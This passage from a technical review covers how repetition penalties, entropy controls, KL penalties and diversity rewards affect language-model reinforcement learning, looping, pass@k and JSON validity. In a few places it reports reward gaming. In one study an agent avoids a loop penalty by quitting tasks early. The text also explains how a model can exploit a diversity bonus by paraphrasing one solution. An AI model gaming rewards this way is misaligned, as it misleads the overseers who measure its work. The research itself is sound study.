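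Adly et al. and Gurgurov et al. each used the repetition term alongside three other rewards. Their final scores reflect the combined effect of all four, so they don't show how much the repetition term contributed.

### Training with and without the term

*MiroMind-M1* isolates the effect of a repetition penalty by comparing two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, one with the penalty and one without. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions was steadier in the run with the repetition penalty. Neither run had a KL penalty, and the paper argues that the repetition penalty helps stop the policy from collapsing into a narrow range of outputs.

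This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from a single pair of runs, which were compared on accuracy and not on the number of loops. AIME scores are also noisy. Each test has only 30 questions, so two answers can move the score by more than 5 points. Across 64 evaluations of the finished model, the two-sided standard deviation was above 8 points. Some of the difference between the two curves could therefore be due to chance.

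In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) found a clear drawback to penalising repetition. They used GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason more briefly. Their main reward adds a length reward to correctness. For each problem, the system stores the length of the shortest correct answer so far. A shorter correct answer earns a bonus, and any longer answer loses reward. In a separate run, they also subtracted the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams, with a weight of 1.0. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

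| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 (2,066) | 79.2 (6,449) | 29.4 (14,615) |
| Length reward | 79.1 (661) | 81.1 (2,978) | 26.6 (8,171) |
| Length reward and repetition term | 73.6 (404) | 73.1 (2,782) | 17.7 (6,996) |
| Length reward based on the average correct answer | 74.5 (413) | 74.9 (2,676) | 18.3 (7,487) |

Adding the repetition term made responses shorter on all three tests and lowered accuracy by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 points. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest longer n-grams and a lower weight. They tried only one setting on one model.

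Their formula is harsher than the usual one because it counts every token inside a repeated n-gram. In the proof that 29 is prime, it would count 10 of the 18 words, a penalty of 0.56. If it includes the first copy of each repeated phrase, it would count 15, a penalty of 0.83. The usual formula gives 0.375.

At this weight, the term can also make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. The length reward has limits that prevent this, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.3 in total and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. Suppose a long correct answer earns 0.3 and has half its tokens inside repeated 3-grams. The repetition term lowers its reward to −0.2, which is less than the −0.1 earned by a short wrong answer with a tenth of its tokens in repeated 3-grams.

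The size of that gap doesn't matter, because Huang and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. With two responses, GRPO gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.1 or by 1. The update would reinforce the wrong answer at full strength. How often this happened is unknown, but it is one way a repetition term could directly reduce accuracy.

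The repetition term may have lowered accuracy by making responses too short, rather than by removing repetition that the reasoning needed. The run in the last row of the table had no repetition term, and its length reward compared each answer with the average length of earlier correct answers instead of the shortest. Its responses became about as short as those in the run with the repetition term, and its accuracy fell almost as far. The published comparison covers only accuracy and length, so it's unclear whether the repetition term reduced looping.

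### Charging each step or the whole episode

An n-gram count can't distinguish useful from useless repetition. The two are easier to tell apart in agents that use tools, because each action has a result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and receives exactly the same result, so checking something again and finding that it has changed doesn't count.

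One study tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. Whenever its history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the agent replaced older parts with a summary. One GRPO run penalised the agent for every looping call. Another gave a single reward based on looping for each episode (one whole attempt at a task). Neither run rewarded the agent for solving the task.

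| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| GRPO, charge on each looping call | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| The same, with some prompts from other environments | 18.3% | 28.3% | 7.1 |
| GRPO, one reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| Preference pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Penalising individual calls was far more effective than rewarding whole episodes, which matches Yeo and colleagues' results from penalising repeated tokens instead of whole responses. The likely reason is the same in both cases. If two of ten calls are loops, a single reward for the episode discourages the eight useful calls as much as the two loops.

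Cutting loops from 57.3% to 15.0% left the success rate almost unchanged, even though the untrained agent had failed more often on tasks in which it looped (85%) than on the others (68%). At this model size, looping may therefore mostly be a sign that the agent is already stuck. The run with mixed prompts had a success rate 3 points higher than the untrained agent's, a small difference on a test of 300 tasks.

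The agent also learned to avoid the penalty by ending the task. Chen and colleagues took 250 points at which an agent had looped and recorded what the model did next before and after training with a penalty on each call. The share of looping calls fell from 15.6% to 5.6%, while the share of cases in which the agent ended the task rose from 3.6% to 26.0%. The agent was no more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop (18.8%, compared with 20.8% before training).

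A short derivation in the paper explains why stopping is attractive. Summaries can hide whether the agent has already made a call. Suppose that, given what the agent can see, every action it takes after the first summary has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being a loop. The expected number of loops is then at least $\delta$ times the expected number of actions. An agent that keeps its expected loops to $\varepsilon$ per task can take at most

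$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

actions on average after that summary. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is five. The agent must either learn to recognise its earlier calls or do less. A reward for solving the task would make stopping early costly, but these runs had none.

The repetition penalty helped more when the agent had less of its history available. One test deleted old history instead of summarising it, a setting the trained agent had not seen during training. The trained agent looped in 24.7% of tasks and solved 25.7%, while the untrained agent looped in 65.3% and solved 18.0%.

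Measures applied only when the agent was running were much less effective. A multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.2 on the untrained agent's tokens raised the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 65.7%. Chen and colleagues also tried a program that blocked repeated calls, but the agent did not propose them in fewer tasks. It proposed repeating an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks with the program and 69.8% without it.

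Direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward, produced the lowest loop rate. It raises the probability of one response relative to another. Chen and colleagues paired each looping call with the first later action in the same episode that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later action. Training on the loop-breaking action alone left loops in 37.7% of tasks, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the looping call. This agent also learned to stop early, ending the task at 24.0% of the 250 points.

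In larger models, the same preference training did raise the share of tasks solved, from 45.1% to 52.3% on Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% on Qwen3-32B, while loops fell by about two-thirds or more. Reducing loops can therefore help a model that can finish the task, but the experiments with a penalty in the reward used only the 8-billion-parameter model.

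## Does preventing repetition make a model's outputs more varied?

Preventing repetition within each response does not encourage the model to answer the same prompt in different ways. A repetition term in the reward, like a sampling penalty, depends on one response at a time, so it does not penalize eight identical responses if none of them repeats text internally.

Diversity across responses depends much less on preventing repetition than on how far training concentrates probability on answers that already earn reward. Engineers can counter this concentration with methods such as looser clipping, entropy control, KL penalties and rewards for different answers.

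No published study appears to have varied a sampling penalty during training and measured diversity across responses, so the argument here relies on how the penalties work and on separate experiments about diversity.

### Removing loops without changing the answers

Suppose a model suggests a name and description for a seaside café. It chooses "The Anchor" 90% of the time and "Gull House" 10% of the time, and the description loops in a fifth of the responses with each name. The table shows the result if training eliminates the looping responses and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

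| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "The Anchor", no loop | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| "The Anchor", loop | 0.18 | 0 |
| "Gull House", no loop | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "Gull House", loop | 0.02 | 0 |

Removing the looping responses leaves the chance that two responses suggest different names at 0.18. If responses with the rarer name loop more often than the others, removing the looping responses even reduces variety. For example, if half of the "Gull House" responses and a tenth of the others loop, the chance falls from 0.18 to 0.11. It would rise if responses with the common name looped more often.

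Preventing loops can help variety indirectly by leaving more usable rollouts. Suppose an unusual correct solution appears in 10% of the responses that finish. If four of eight rollouts loop to the token cap, the probability that at least one of the other four contains it is 0.34. If all eight finish, the probability is 0.57. Training is then more likely to find the unusual solution, although it still earns no more reward than the usual one.

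### How rewards narrow the range of answers

Training can reduce variety even among answers that earn the same reward. Suppose a model solving a problem gives correct solution X with probability 0.6, correct solution Y with probability 0.1, and wrong answer W with probability 0.3. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.7. X and Y each have an advantage of +0.3, and W has an advantage of −0.7.

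If each answer has its own logit, the average policy-gradient update changes that logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The changes are +0.18 for X, +0.03 for Y and −0.21 for W. X's logit rises six times as much as Y's because the sampler draws X six times as often. Y's probability falls slightly, despite its positive advantage, because X's logit rises much more.

The reward may never reverse this. Once all the responses in a GRPO group are correct, their advantages are zero, so the reward can't make Y more likely again. If Y becomes so rare that the sampler stops drawing it, training can't reinforce it.

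Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for how an update changes entropy. For a small change $\Delta z_a$ in the logit of each possible token $a$,

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. In the example above it is 0.057, so entropy falls by 0.057 nats per unit of step size. If only the rare answer Y were correct, the covariance would be −0.024 and entropy would rise. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the model's most likely answers already earn reward.

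This decline can occur even when every rollout comes from the exact policy, so it is separate from the drift caused by altered sampling. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) also derives an example of that drift, the effect of temperature.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The covariance stayed mostly positive, and entropy fell almost to zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Stopping early to preserve entropy would therefore have meant giving up a similar share of the performance gain.

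They also fitted a curve relating performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy falls to zero, performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this to mean that training uses up entropy to increase reward, until no entropy is left.

The curve describes runs without entropy control, and a close fit doesn't prove that low entropy limits performance, since both change during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no stable relationship between entropy and performance across training methods. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 61% and 71% on MATH500 with greedy decoding.

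### Measuring the loss of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an important early measurement of output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating example summaries and then with PPO and a learned reward model. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1.

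After PPO, summaries of the same post were much less diverse in wording, measured by distinct n-grams, and in meaning, measured by distances between sentence embeddings. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, where diversity also fell, but only slightly. They used the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the imitation-trained model for each post. The chosen summaries were at least as diverse across posts as ordinary samples on the first two measures, so the reward model's scores alone don't explain the decline.

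The result may not extend to all chat responses, because initial tests on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on longer answers. The models trained with PPO also wrote more, which made comparisons harder.

The later paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Researchers who compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model can therefore blame reinforcement learning for a loss of diversity that happened during supervised fine-tuning, as the results of Karouzos and colleagues also suggest.

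### The dispute over pass@k

For reasoning models, the main dispute is whether training reduces the range of problems that a model can solve in many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this using pass@k at large $k$. If training taught new reasoning, the trained model should solve problems that the base model could not. The base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely.

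*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among several studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. Suppose training raises a model's probability of solving an easy problem from 0.5 to 0.95 per attempt, but lowers its probability of solving a hard one from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.48, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.61.

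The trained model in this example can still solve the hard problem, and would do so with probability 0.99 given 5,000 attempts. A lower pass@256 shows that correct solutions have become too rare to find in 256 tries, which matters for exploration, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer produce them.

Large values of $k$ also reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly has a 64% chance of getting a given answer right at least once in 1,024 tries. To address this, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also included manual checks and coding tasks, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass all the tests.

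By contrast, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can first expand the range of problems a model can solve and then make the model more reliable within that range. The researchers trained base models with up to a trillion parameters and describe an early "discovery" phase followed by a longer "sharpening" phase. A study's conclusion could then depend on which stage of training it measures.

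The training method also affects how varied the outputs are. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better pass@k throughout training after adjusting the clipping limits. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO had the best greedy accuracy on MATH500 at 7 billion parameters, but two other methods scored higher on pass@64 (94.8% and 94.0%, compared with DAPO's 92.6%).

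There is reasonable evidence that common reinforcement learning recipes can lower pass@k, but not that reinforcement learning must do so. If preventing loops let more attempts reach an answer, it would raise pass@k even without making the answers more varied. A useful comparison would therefore report distinct correct solutions and the share of unfinished responses alongside pass@k.

### Raising the upper clip

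Because PPO's clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With the usual limit of 0.2, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 on one batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so the clip never stops its probability from approaching 1.

*DAPO* (2025) found that entropy fell quickly in its initial PPO and GRPO experiments, and that the responses within some groups became nearly identical. Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch. If it rose by the maximum in every batch, it would reach 0.5 after 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old limit.

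The lower limit stays the same because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* supports this reasoning by proving, for random rewards and under certain assumptions, that clipping tokens with positive advantages lowers entropy and clipping tokens with negative advantages raises it.

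In the *DAPO* experiments, Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and coincided with an increase in AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%. This small gain came at one step in a sequence of changes to a single recipe. *DAPO* also reports that samples became more diverse, but its main evidence is the entropy curve, not a measure of how responses differ.

The same change has had different effects in other studies. Tang and colleagues found that DAPO learned faster than GRPO on a 104-billion-parameter model but was more prone to entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO's entropy rose uncontrollably in some runs.

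Numerical rounding may explain some of these differences. Petrenko and colleagues showed that rounding log-probabilities to BF16, a common 16-bit format, makes the measured importance ratios too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which works against Clip-Higher. After the researchers fixed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in one DAPO setup rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

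### Controlling entropy directly

The oldest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, but the size of the bonus is hard to set. The company Applied Compute warns that too large a bonus makes the text incoherent and that the workable range changes during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, found no stable setting for a bonus applied to every token.

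Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that reduce entropy, which were already likely and received a high advantage. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of these tokens. KL-Cov keeps their gradients but adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

The table gives accuracy in per cent from verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page accompanying the paper's code. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

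| Training | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Both covariance methods raised average accuracy, especially on the larger model. Late in training, entropy was more than ten times higher with KL-Cov than with plain GRPO. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on AMC, another competition, at both model sizes, contrary to verl's claim of improvements on every benchmark. The scores don't measure whether the correct solutions became more varied.

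Other teams have had mixed results with Clip-Cov. *What Broke & Why* reports that it kept entropy within a steady band. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, it gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter run collapsed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and responses grew until they hit the token cap. Nearly every response was failing by then, so most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to clip.

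Petrenko and colleagues adjust the advantages instead. Their method, REPO, subtracts a multiple of the token's log-probability, measured relative to the average at that position:

$$A'_t = A_t - \beta_t\left(\log \pi(a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log \pi(a)]\right)$$

In the simpler version, $\beta_t$ is a small number $\zeta$ times the size of the advantage. If $\zeta=0.05$ and a token's log-probability is 2 below average, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.1 and one of −1 becomes −0.9. Unlikely tokens are therefore reinforced more when the advantage is positive and penalized less when it is negative. A controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. It can also reverse the sign if entropy keeps rising.

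A second method, ADAPO, applies the same idea to clipping. It starts with DAPO's upper limit of 0.28, raises it by 5% when entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32.

The experiments used Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the GRPO and DAPO methods they modify. When models trained on one environment continued training on the other, the GRPO model did poorly, while the DAPO and REPO models kept learning.

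However, the most accurate AppWorld model used neither method. It was trained with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, using only fresh rollouts for each update and the more precise number format. With 32 billion parameters, it completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Fresh data and accurate ratios may preserve enough entropy without an explicit control.

### The KL penalty

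A KL penalty could preserve variety by keeping the policy close to a more varied reference model. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability. At the optimum, training with a KL coefficient $\beta$ changes their relative probabilities to

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \exp\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two answers that start out equally likely stay equally likely if their rewards are equal. With $\beta=0.05$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer 7.4 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.5 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. In theory, the penalty preserves variety only among answers with nearly equal rewards, and a larger $\beta$ preserves more of it.

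In practice, however, Kirk and colleagues found that increasing the KL coefficient reduced both the quality of the summaries and the diversity among summaries of the same post. The formula doesn't explain this result, which may reflect how PPO approaches the optimum. The result shows at least that a stronger KL penalty isn't a dependable way to restore variety.

Tang and colleagues report that when they trained their 104-billion-parameter model without the penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. Adding the penalty held entropy at a healthy level, and the reward kept improving. The coefficient was only 0.0001, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

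The KL penalty may have helped by keeping training numerically stable rather than by keeping answers varied. In the run without it, the gap between the generating program's probabilities and the learner's grew without limit. In a separate comparison, training collapsed within about 800 steps when the importance ratios were not corrected for this gap, and stayed stable when they were. After retraining the base model on shorter solutions had reduced the gap, Tang and colleagues removed the penalty for the next stage because they thought it would restrict exploration.

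These results don't directly contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, because one study measured differences between summaries, while the other measured next-token entropy and whether training collapsed. Applied Compute identifies a more basic limitation: the penalty conflates variety with similarity to the reference model. If the reference model almost always gives the same answer, keeping the trained model close to it preserves that lack of variety.

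### Rewarding different answers

The remedies above act on token probabilities without checking whether two responses to a prompt differ. Scoring several responses together is more direct. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses updates in which every action in a sampled set receives the same score, based on the whole set.

In a variation on the example with X, Y and W, the sampler draws two answers at a time, and each pair's score is the number of different correct answers it contains. A pair of Xs scores 1, as does X with W, but X with Y scores 2. The table compares the average changes in the logits.

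| Answer | Starting probability | Change with separate rewards | Change with a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, common and correct | 0.6 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Y, rare and correct | 0.1 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| W, wrong | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

With the shared reward, the correct answers X and Y both become more likely, and the wrong answer W becomes less likely. Entropy still falls, by about 0.022 nats per unit of step size, because W loses probability. But Y gains more than X, so the two correct answers become more evenly balanced, which a graph of entropy alone would not show.

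Another option is to give each response a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group are correct, but seven answer X and one answers Y. If the reward depends only on correctness, every advantage is zero. If correctness is multiplied by the share of other responses with a different answer, each X response receives a reward of 1/7 and the Y response receives 1. The advantages are then −0.38 for each X response and +2.65 for the Y response.

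Multiplying the correctness reward by the diversity bonus means a wrong answer gets no reward for being different. If the bonus were added instead, a large enough one could make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also combines the two aims.

A model can hack a diversity bonus by exploiting how it defines "different". If the bonus counts different words, the model can earn it by paraphrasing one solution eight times. If the bonus counts different final answers, it can't reward alternative proofs of the same result. When a question has only one acceptable answer, GRPO's rescaling may turn tiny differences in the bonus into large advantages.

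### High entropy without useful variety

Random text scores very well on simple measures of diversity. Three responses made of random words could have no repeated bigrams within any response and none in common between responses, so they would score at least as well on both measures as three good descriptions of the sea.

Gibberish can also accompany rising entropy in real training runs. *DAPO* found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. When each response had equal weight in the loss, each token in a long response counted for less, so training did not penalise these patterns effectively. Entropy and response length rose in an unhealthy way. Giving every token equal weight reduced the problem, and average AIME accuracy rose by one point. A repetition penalty may also fail to reduce gibberish, as in the ARC project's training log.

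Even coherent text can have high entropy merely because its wording varies. If a model is equally likely to begin the next sentence with "so", "thus", "hence" or "then", the entropy of that choice is 1.39 nats, though the argument may be the same each time. An even choice between two methods of solving a problem has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but it matters much more. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) shows that the formula from Cui and colleagues can separate changes in scaffolding words from changes in content.

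High entropy is not enough for exploration either. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of individual tokens, kept entropy high but gave the model little incentive to develop longer reasoning. They judged it poorly suited to early training.

A test of whether a repetition penalty improves variety should count the different correct or acceptable answers in a fixed number of samples, with the penalty turned off. For open-ended writing, it should compare meaning as well as wording, and only among responses that meet the same quality standard. Otherwise, a penalty that replaces loops with gibberish could appear to increase variety.

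## How do repetition penalties and training rewards affect required output formats?

Structured formats require repetition. A JSON file uses the same quotation marks, colons and braces throughout, and records in a list usually share field names. A closing tag repeats the name of the opening one, and a table of numbers reuses the same ten digits. A repetition penalty applied during sampling makes these repeated tokens less likely.

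Loops also break formats, because a response that repeats a record until it reaches the token cap never closes its brackets. A repetition penalty can therefore raise or lower format adherence, depending on whether looping or missing punctuation causes more format errors.

### Required repetition in a JSON record

Take a list of two people:

`[{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}, {"name": "Alan", "age": 63}]`

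If each word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one token and spaces are ignored, the second record has 16 tokens. All of them except "Alan" have already appeared, so the penalty applies to the other 15. This count is simplified, because real models often merge neighbouring punctuation marks into one token.

Suppose the model has written `"name` in the second record and should next write the closing quotation mark, which has a logit of 20. The best unused alternative is an underscore, which has a logit of 16 and would start a different field name, such as `name_full`.

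| Multiplicative penalty | Logit of the quotation mark | Its probability against the underscore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 18.18 | 0.90 |
| 1.3 | 15.38 | 0.35 |

Greedy decoding still writes the quotation mark at 1.1, but at 1.3 it writes the underscore. Hollows gives the general condition. If the right token has a positive logit $z$ and leads an unused alternative by a gap $g$, a penalty $\rho$ makes greedy decoding choose the alternative when

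$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

With $z=20$, the penalty reverses any lead smaller than 1.8 at $\rho=1.1$ and any lead smaller than 4.6 at $\rho=1.3$.

Hollows checked this condition on StarCoder2-7B, a coding model, at 48,919 positions in its answers to programming problems. The condition predicted almost perfectly where the penalty would change the model's choice, and all 27,720 changes went to the second most likely token. Hollows also predicted that the penalty would corrupt the most confident tokens first, but the data showed that the vulnerable tokens are those with a small lead over the alternative.

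### How much JSON a penalty breaks

In the main test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used greedy decoding to write a complete JSON object for each of 200 real-world schemas. Hollows counted how many objects parsed and matched their schema.

| Version of the multiplicative penalty | No penalty | 1.1 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits, in Transformers | 97% | 95.5% | 23% |
| Raw logits, in vLLM | 97% | – | 24% |
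| Raw logits, in llama.cpp | 97% | – | 29% |
| Raw logits, in llama.cpp, latest 64 tokens only | – | – | 12% |
| Log-probabilities, in Transformers | 97% | 97.5% | 97% |

A penalty of 1.1 reduced the number of schemas satisfied by only three out of 200, so the collapse happens somewhere between 1.1 and 1.3. Most objects that were still valid at 1.3 came from schemas with no required fields, which a nearly empty object can satisfy. Limiting the penalty to recent text made the results worse, because punctuation is almost always recent, while older words are no longer penalized and become more likely to replace it.

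At the same setting, the log-probability version in the last row of the table is a much weaker penalty than the raw-logit version, so its result doesn't show that it solves the problem. For a fair comparison, Hollows searched for settings at which the two versions suppressed repetition equally on ordinary prose. Where such settings existed, both versions produced valid JSON every time in a small test of six schemas. On the coding model, the log-probability version avoids the collapse only because it never becomes as strong as the raw-logit penalty of 1.3.

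A repetition penalty can also make a model worse at writing code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 59% of a set of programming problems without a penalty and 47% with a raw-logit penalty of 1.1, although that setting barely affected its JSON. With the log-probability penalty matched to that setting on prose, it solved 53%, but this penalty also suppressed less repetition in code. At weaker matched settings, the model solved the same number of problems with either penalty.

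Hollows classifies presence and frequency penalties as immune to this corruption, but the published JSON results cover only multiplicative penalties. The claim is sound for shifts in the overall level of the logits but doubtful for punctuation. A presence penalty of 1 still puts an unused token ahead of a used one whose logit was less than 1 higher. A frequency penalty could do far more harm because it grows with each use, and 20 records like those in the example use 120 quotation marks.

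### When loops do more damage than the penalty

Chat models can loop more often on demanding structured tasks than in prose. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked models for JSON, tables, logs and similar output of up to 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of these responses and in none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of its structured responses and 7% of its prose.

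A multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.1, counted over the latest 4,096 tokens, raised the share of Qwen3-4B's JSON outputs that parsed from 26.7% to 51.1%. The gain is large, though each setting had just 45 responses. In the test by Hollows, the same nominal penalty slightly reduced validity, but the model there almost always produced valid JSON without it.

*templar* (2026), which uses language models to build templates for radiology reports, found a similar link between repetition loops and broken JSON. Repetition was concentrated in the outputs that a strict parser rejected. One recovered list had 1,719 entries but only six different values. Repetition probably fills the output until it reaches the length limit, which cuts off the closing brackets. The paper describes the link as an association because it does not show that repetition caused every truncation.

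Some repetition penalties are designed to exempt punctuation. DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. With the default settings, DRY subtracts $0.8 \times 1.75^{m-2}$ from the logit of a token that would extend a match of $m$ tokens, for $m$ of at least 2. It never penalises newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, which are called breakers, and it restarts the match after each one. When Chen and Wang removed the breakers, JSON validity roughly halved.

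The breakers also limit the penalty's ability to stop loops. In the list of people, the longest stretch without a breaker is five tokens: two digits, a closing brace, a comma and an opening brace. The match is therefore at most four tokens long when the model chooses the next one, and the penalty never exceeds 2.45 logits, even if the same record repeats a thousand times. A token with a probability of 0.999 would still have a probability of about 0.989 after the penalty. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would then discard every alternative, so the model could not leave the loop at that token.

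Chen and Wang propose counting how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, whether or not those tokens include breakers. The penalty starts at the second earlier occurrence and triples with each further one. In 1,800 structured responses from five models, 150 looped to the length limit with DRY alone and none did with the count added. On requests to copy text verbatim, however, DRY cut the completion rate from above 90% to about 10%, both with and without the count.

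### Format failures during GRPO training

No published study appears to have measured how well models follow a required format when their training rollouts are generated with a sampling penalty. We can infer the effect on training from the arithmetic and from what happens when every response fails for another reason.

Training samples tokens at random, so a repetition penalty can break a required format even when greedy decoding would get it right. Suppose a JSON object contains 100 required tokens that have all appeared earlier. At each of these positions, the required token has a logit of 20, the only alternative is an unused token with a logit of 12, and choosing the alternative makes the object invalid. Greedy decoding makes no mistakes even with a penalty of 1.3. Sampling at temperature 1 produces an invalid object 3% of the time without a penalty, 19% of the time with a penalty of 1.1,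 and 96% of the time with a penalty of 1.3.

If invalid objects earn zero reward, then with a repetition penalty of 1.3, all eight responses earn zero in 75% of GRPO groups. The model learns nothing from these groups because their rewards don't differ. The task might be easy for the model, but in these groups the penalty keeps valid answers from reaching the checker.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a run that failed in this way for a different reason. The model was learning a number puzzle called Countdown, and a 256-token cap cut off every response. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. When the reward is flat, Verma advises checking first whether responses finish, then whether the checker can read them, and only then suspecting the algorithm.

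Groups with a few valid responses have a different problem. In the example with a penalty of 1.3, an object with 30 required tokens would be valid 37% of the time, compared with 4% for one with 100. If the reward checks only validity and some fields are optional, GRPO would favour responses that omit those fields, and the model could learn to write emptier objects. This is also an inference, not a measured result, though nearly empty objects did survive in the test by Hollows.

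One could exclude responses without a readable answer from the update, as *RH-Detect* (2026) does. It trained a model to estimate the probability that a transcript contains reward hacking and to put the number in a box. Responses without a readable number had zero advantage, so training neither rewarded nor penalised them. The trained model still gave usable numbers more often, although formatting remained difficult on long transcripts. If a repetition penalty is applied during sampling, this approach would avoid training the model against errors that the penalty caused, but it would also remove the direct pressure on the model to correct its own formatting errors.

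### What a format reward teaches

A format reward scores a response on structure that a program can check. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, gave a mathematics model a reward of 1 if its response contained `\boxed{}` with valid mathematical content, even if the answer was wrong, and 0 otherwise.

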